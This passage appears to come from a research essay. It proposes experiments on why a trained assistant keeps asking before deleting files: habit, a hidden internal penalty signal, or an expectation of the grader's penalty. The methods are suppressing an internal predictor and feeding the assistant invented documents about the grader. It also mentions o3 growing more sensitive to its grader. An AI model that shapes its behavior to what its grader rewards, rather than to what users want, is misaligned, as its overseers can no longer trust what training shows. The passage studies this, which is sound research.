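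The researchers would then remove the penalty and continue training, with a slightly lower reward for asking than for deleting because asking takes time. If asking earns 0.05 less, the simple softmax policy takes about 2,500 updates to go from 5 percent deletions to 50 percent. The researchers would give the same training to a comparison assistant that deletes just as rarely but was never penalized for deleting.

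The researchers would measure both the predictor and the rate of asking in each saved copy. If the predictor faded while the assistant went on asking, the result would resemble the decline of fear in Kamin's rats. It would not yet show why the assistant went on asking, because even a faint signal might be enough to sustain the behavior.

To test the explanations, researchers would take copies of the assistant that still asked often and suppress the predictor in some of them. They would give other copies invented documents about the penalty. Some of these copies would learn that the grader no longer penalizes deletion but that users still want the assistant to ask, and others would learn that the grader still penalizes deletion but that users don't mind it. The explanations predict different results in these cases.

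| What keeps the assistant asking | If researchers suppress the predictor | If the assistant learns that the penalty has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | It keeps asking | It keeps asking |
| Hidden signal | It asks less | It keeps asking while the predictor stays active |
| Expectation of a penalty | It asks less if the predictor carries the expectation | It asks less |

Suppose the assistant normally asks 90 percent of the time. If suppressing the predictor lowers this to 30 percent, but documents saying the penalty has ended lower it only to 85 percent, a hidden signal is the best explanation. If the documents lower it to 30 percent and suppressing the predictor has no effect, the assistant probably relies on an expectation stored elsewhere in the network. If both lower it substantially, researchers should check whether the documents also weakened the predictor. If they did, the expectation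 and the signal may be the same thing.

An assistant that asks for the users' sake would ask more in the version where users want it to, even though asking no longer affects its grade. If neither the documents nor the suppression changes the assistant's behavior, habit is the most likely explanation, provided that the assistant can recall the documents while it works. A hidden signal could still have moved to activations that nobody suppressed. To address this, the researchers could search each later copy again for anything that predicts the penalty and suppress whatever they find.

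Strengthening the predictor would be a useful addition but not a substitute. If a late copy asks more often when researchers strengthen the predictor, the signal can still influence the response, but the response may not depend on it. The same is true of the frightening signal that made well-trained rats shuttle more.

Repeating the test at several stages would show whether a habit takes over from the predictor, much as Klein and colleagues thought avoidance had become automatic in their rats. Researchers could also train some assistants on a single kind of folder and others on hundreds of different tasks, giving both groups the same number of penalties. If the narrow training left a habit and the varied training left an expectation, this would help explain why o3 became more sensitive to its grader with training while overtrained rats stopped responding to a change in their safety signal.
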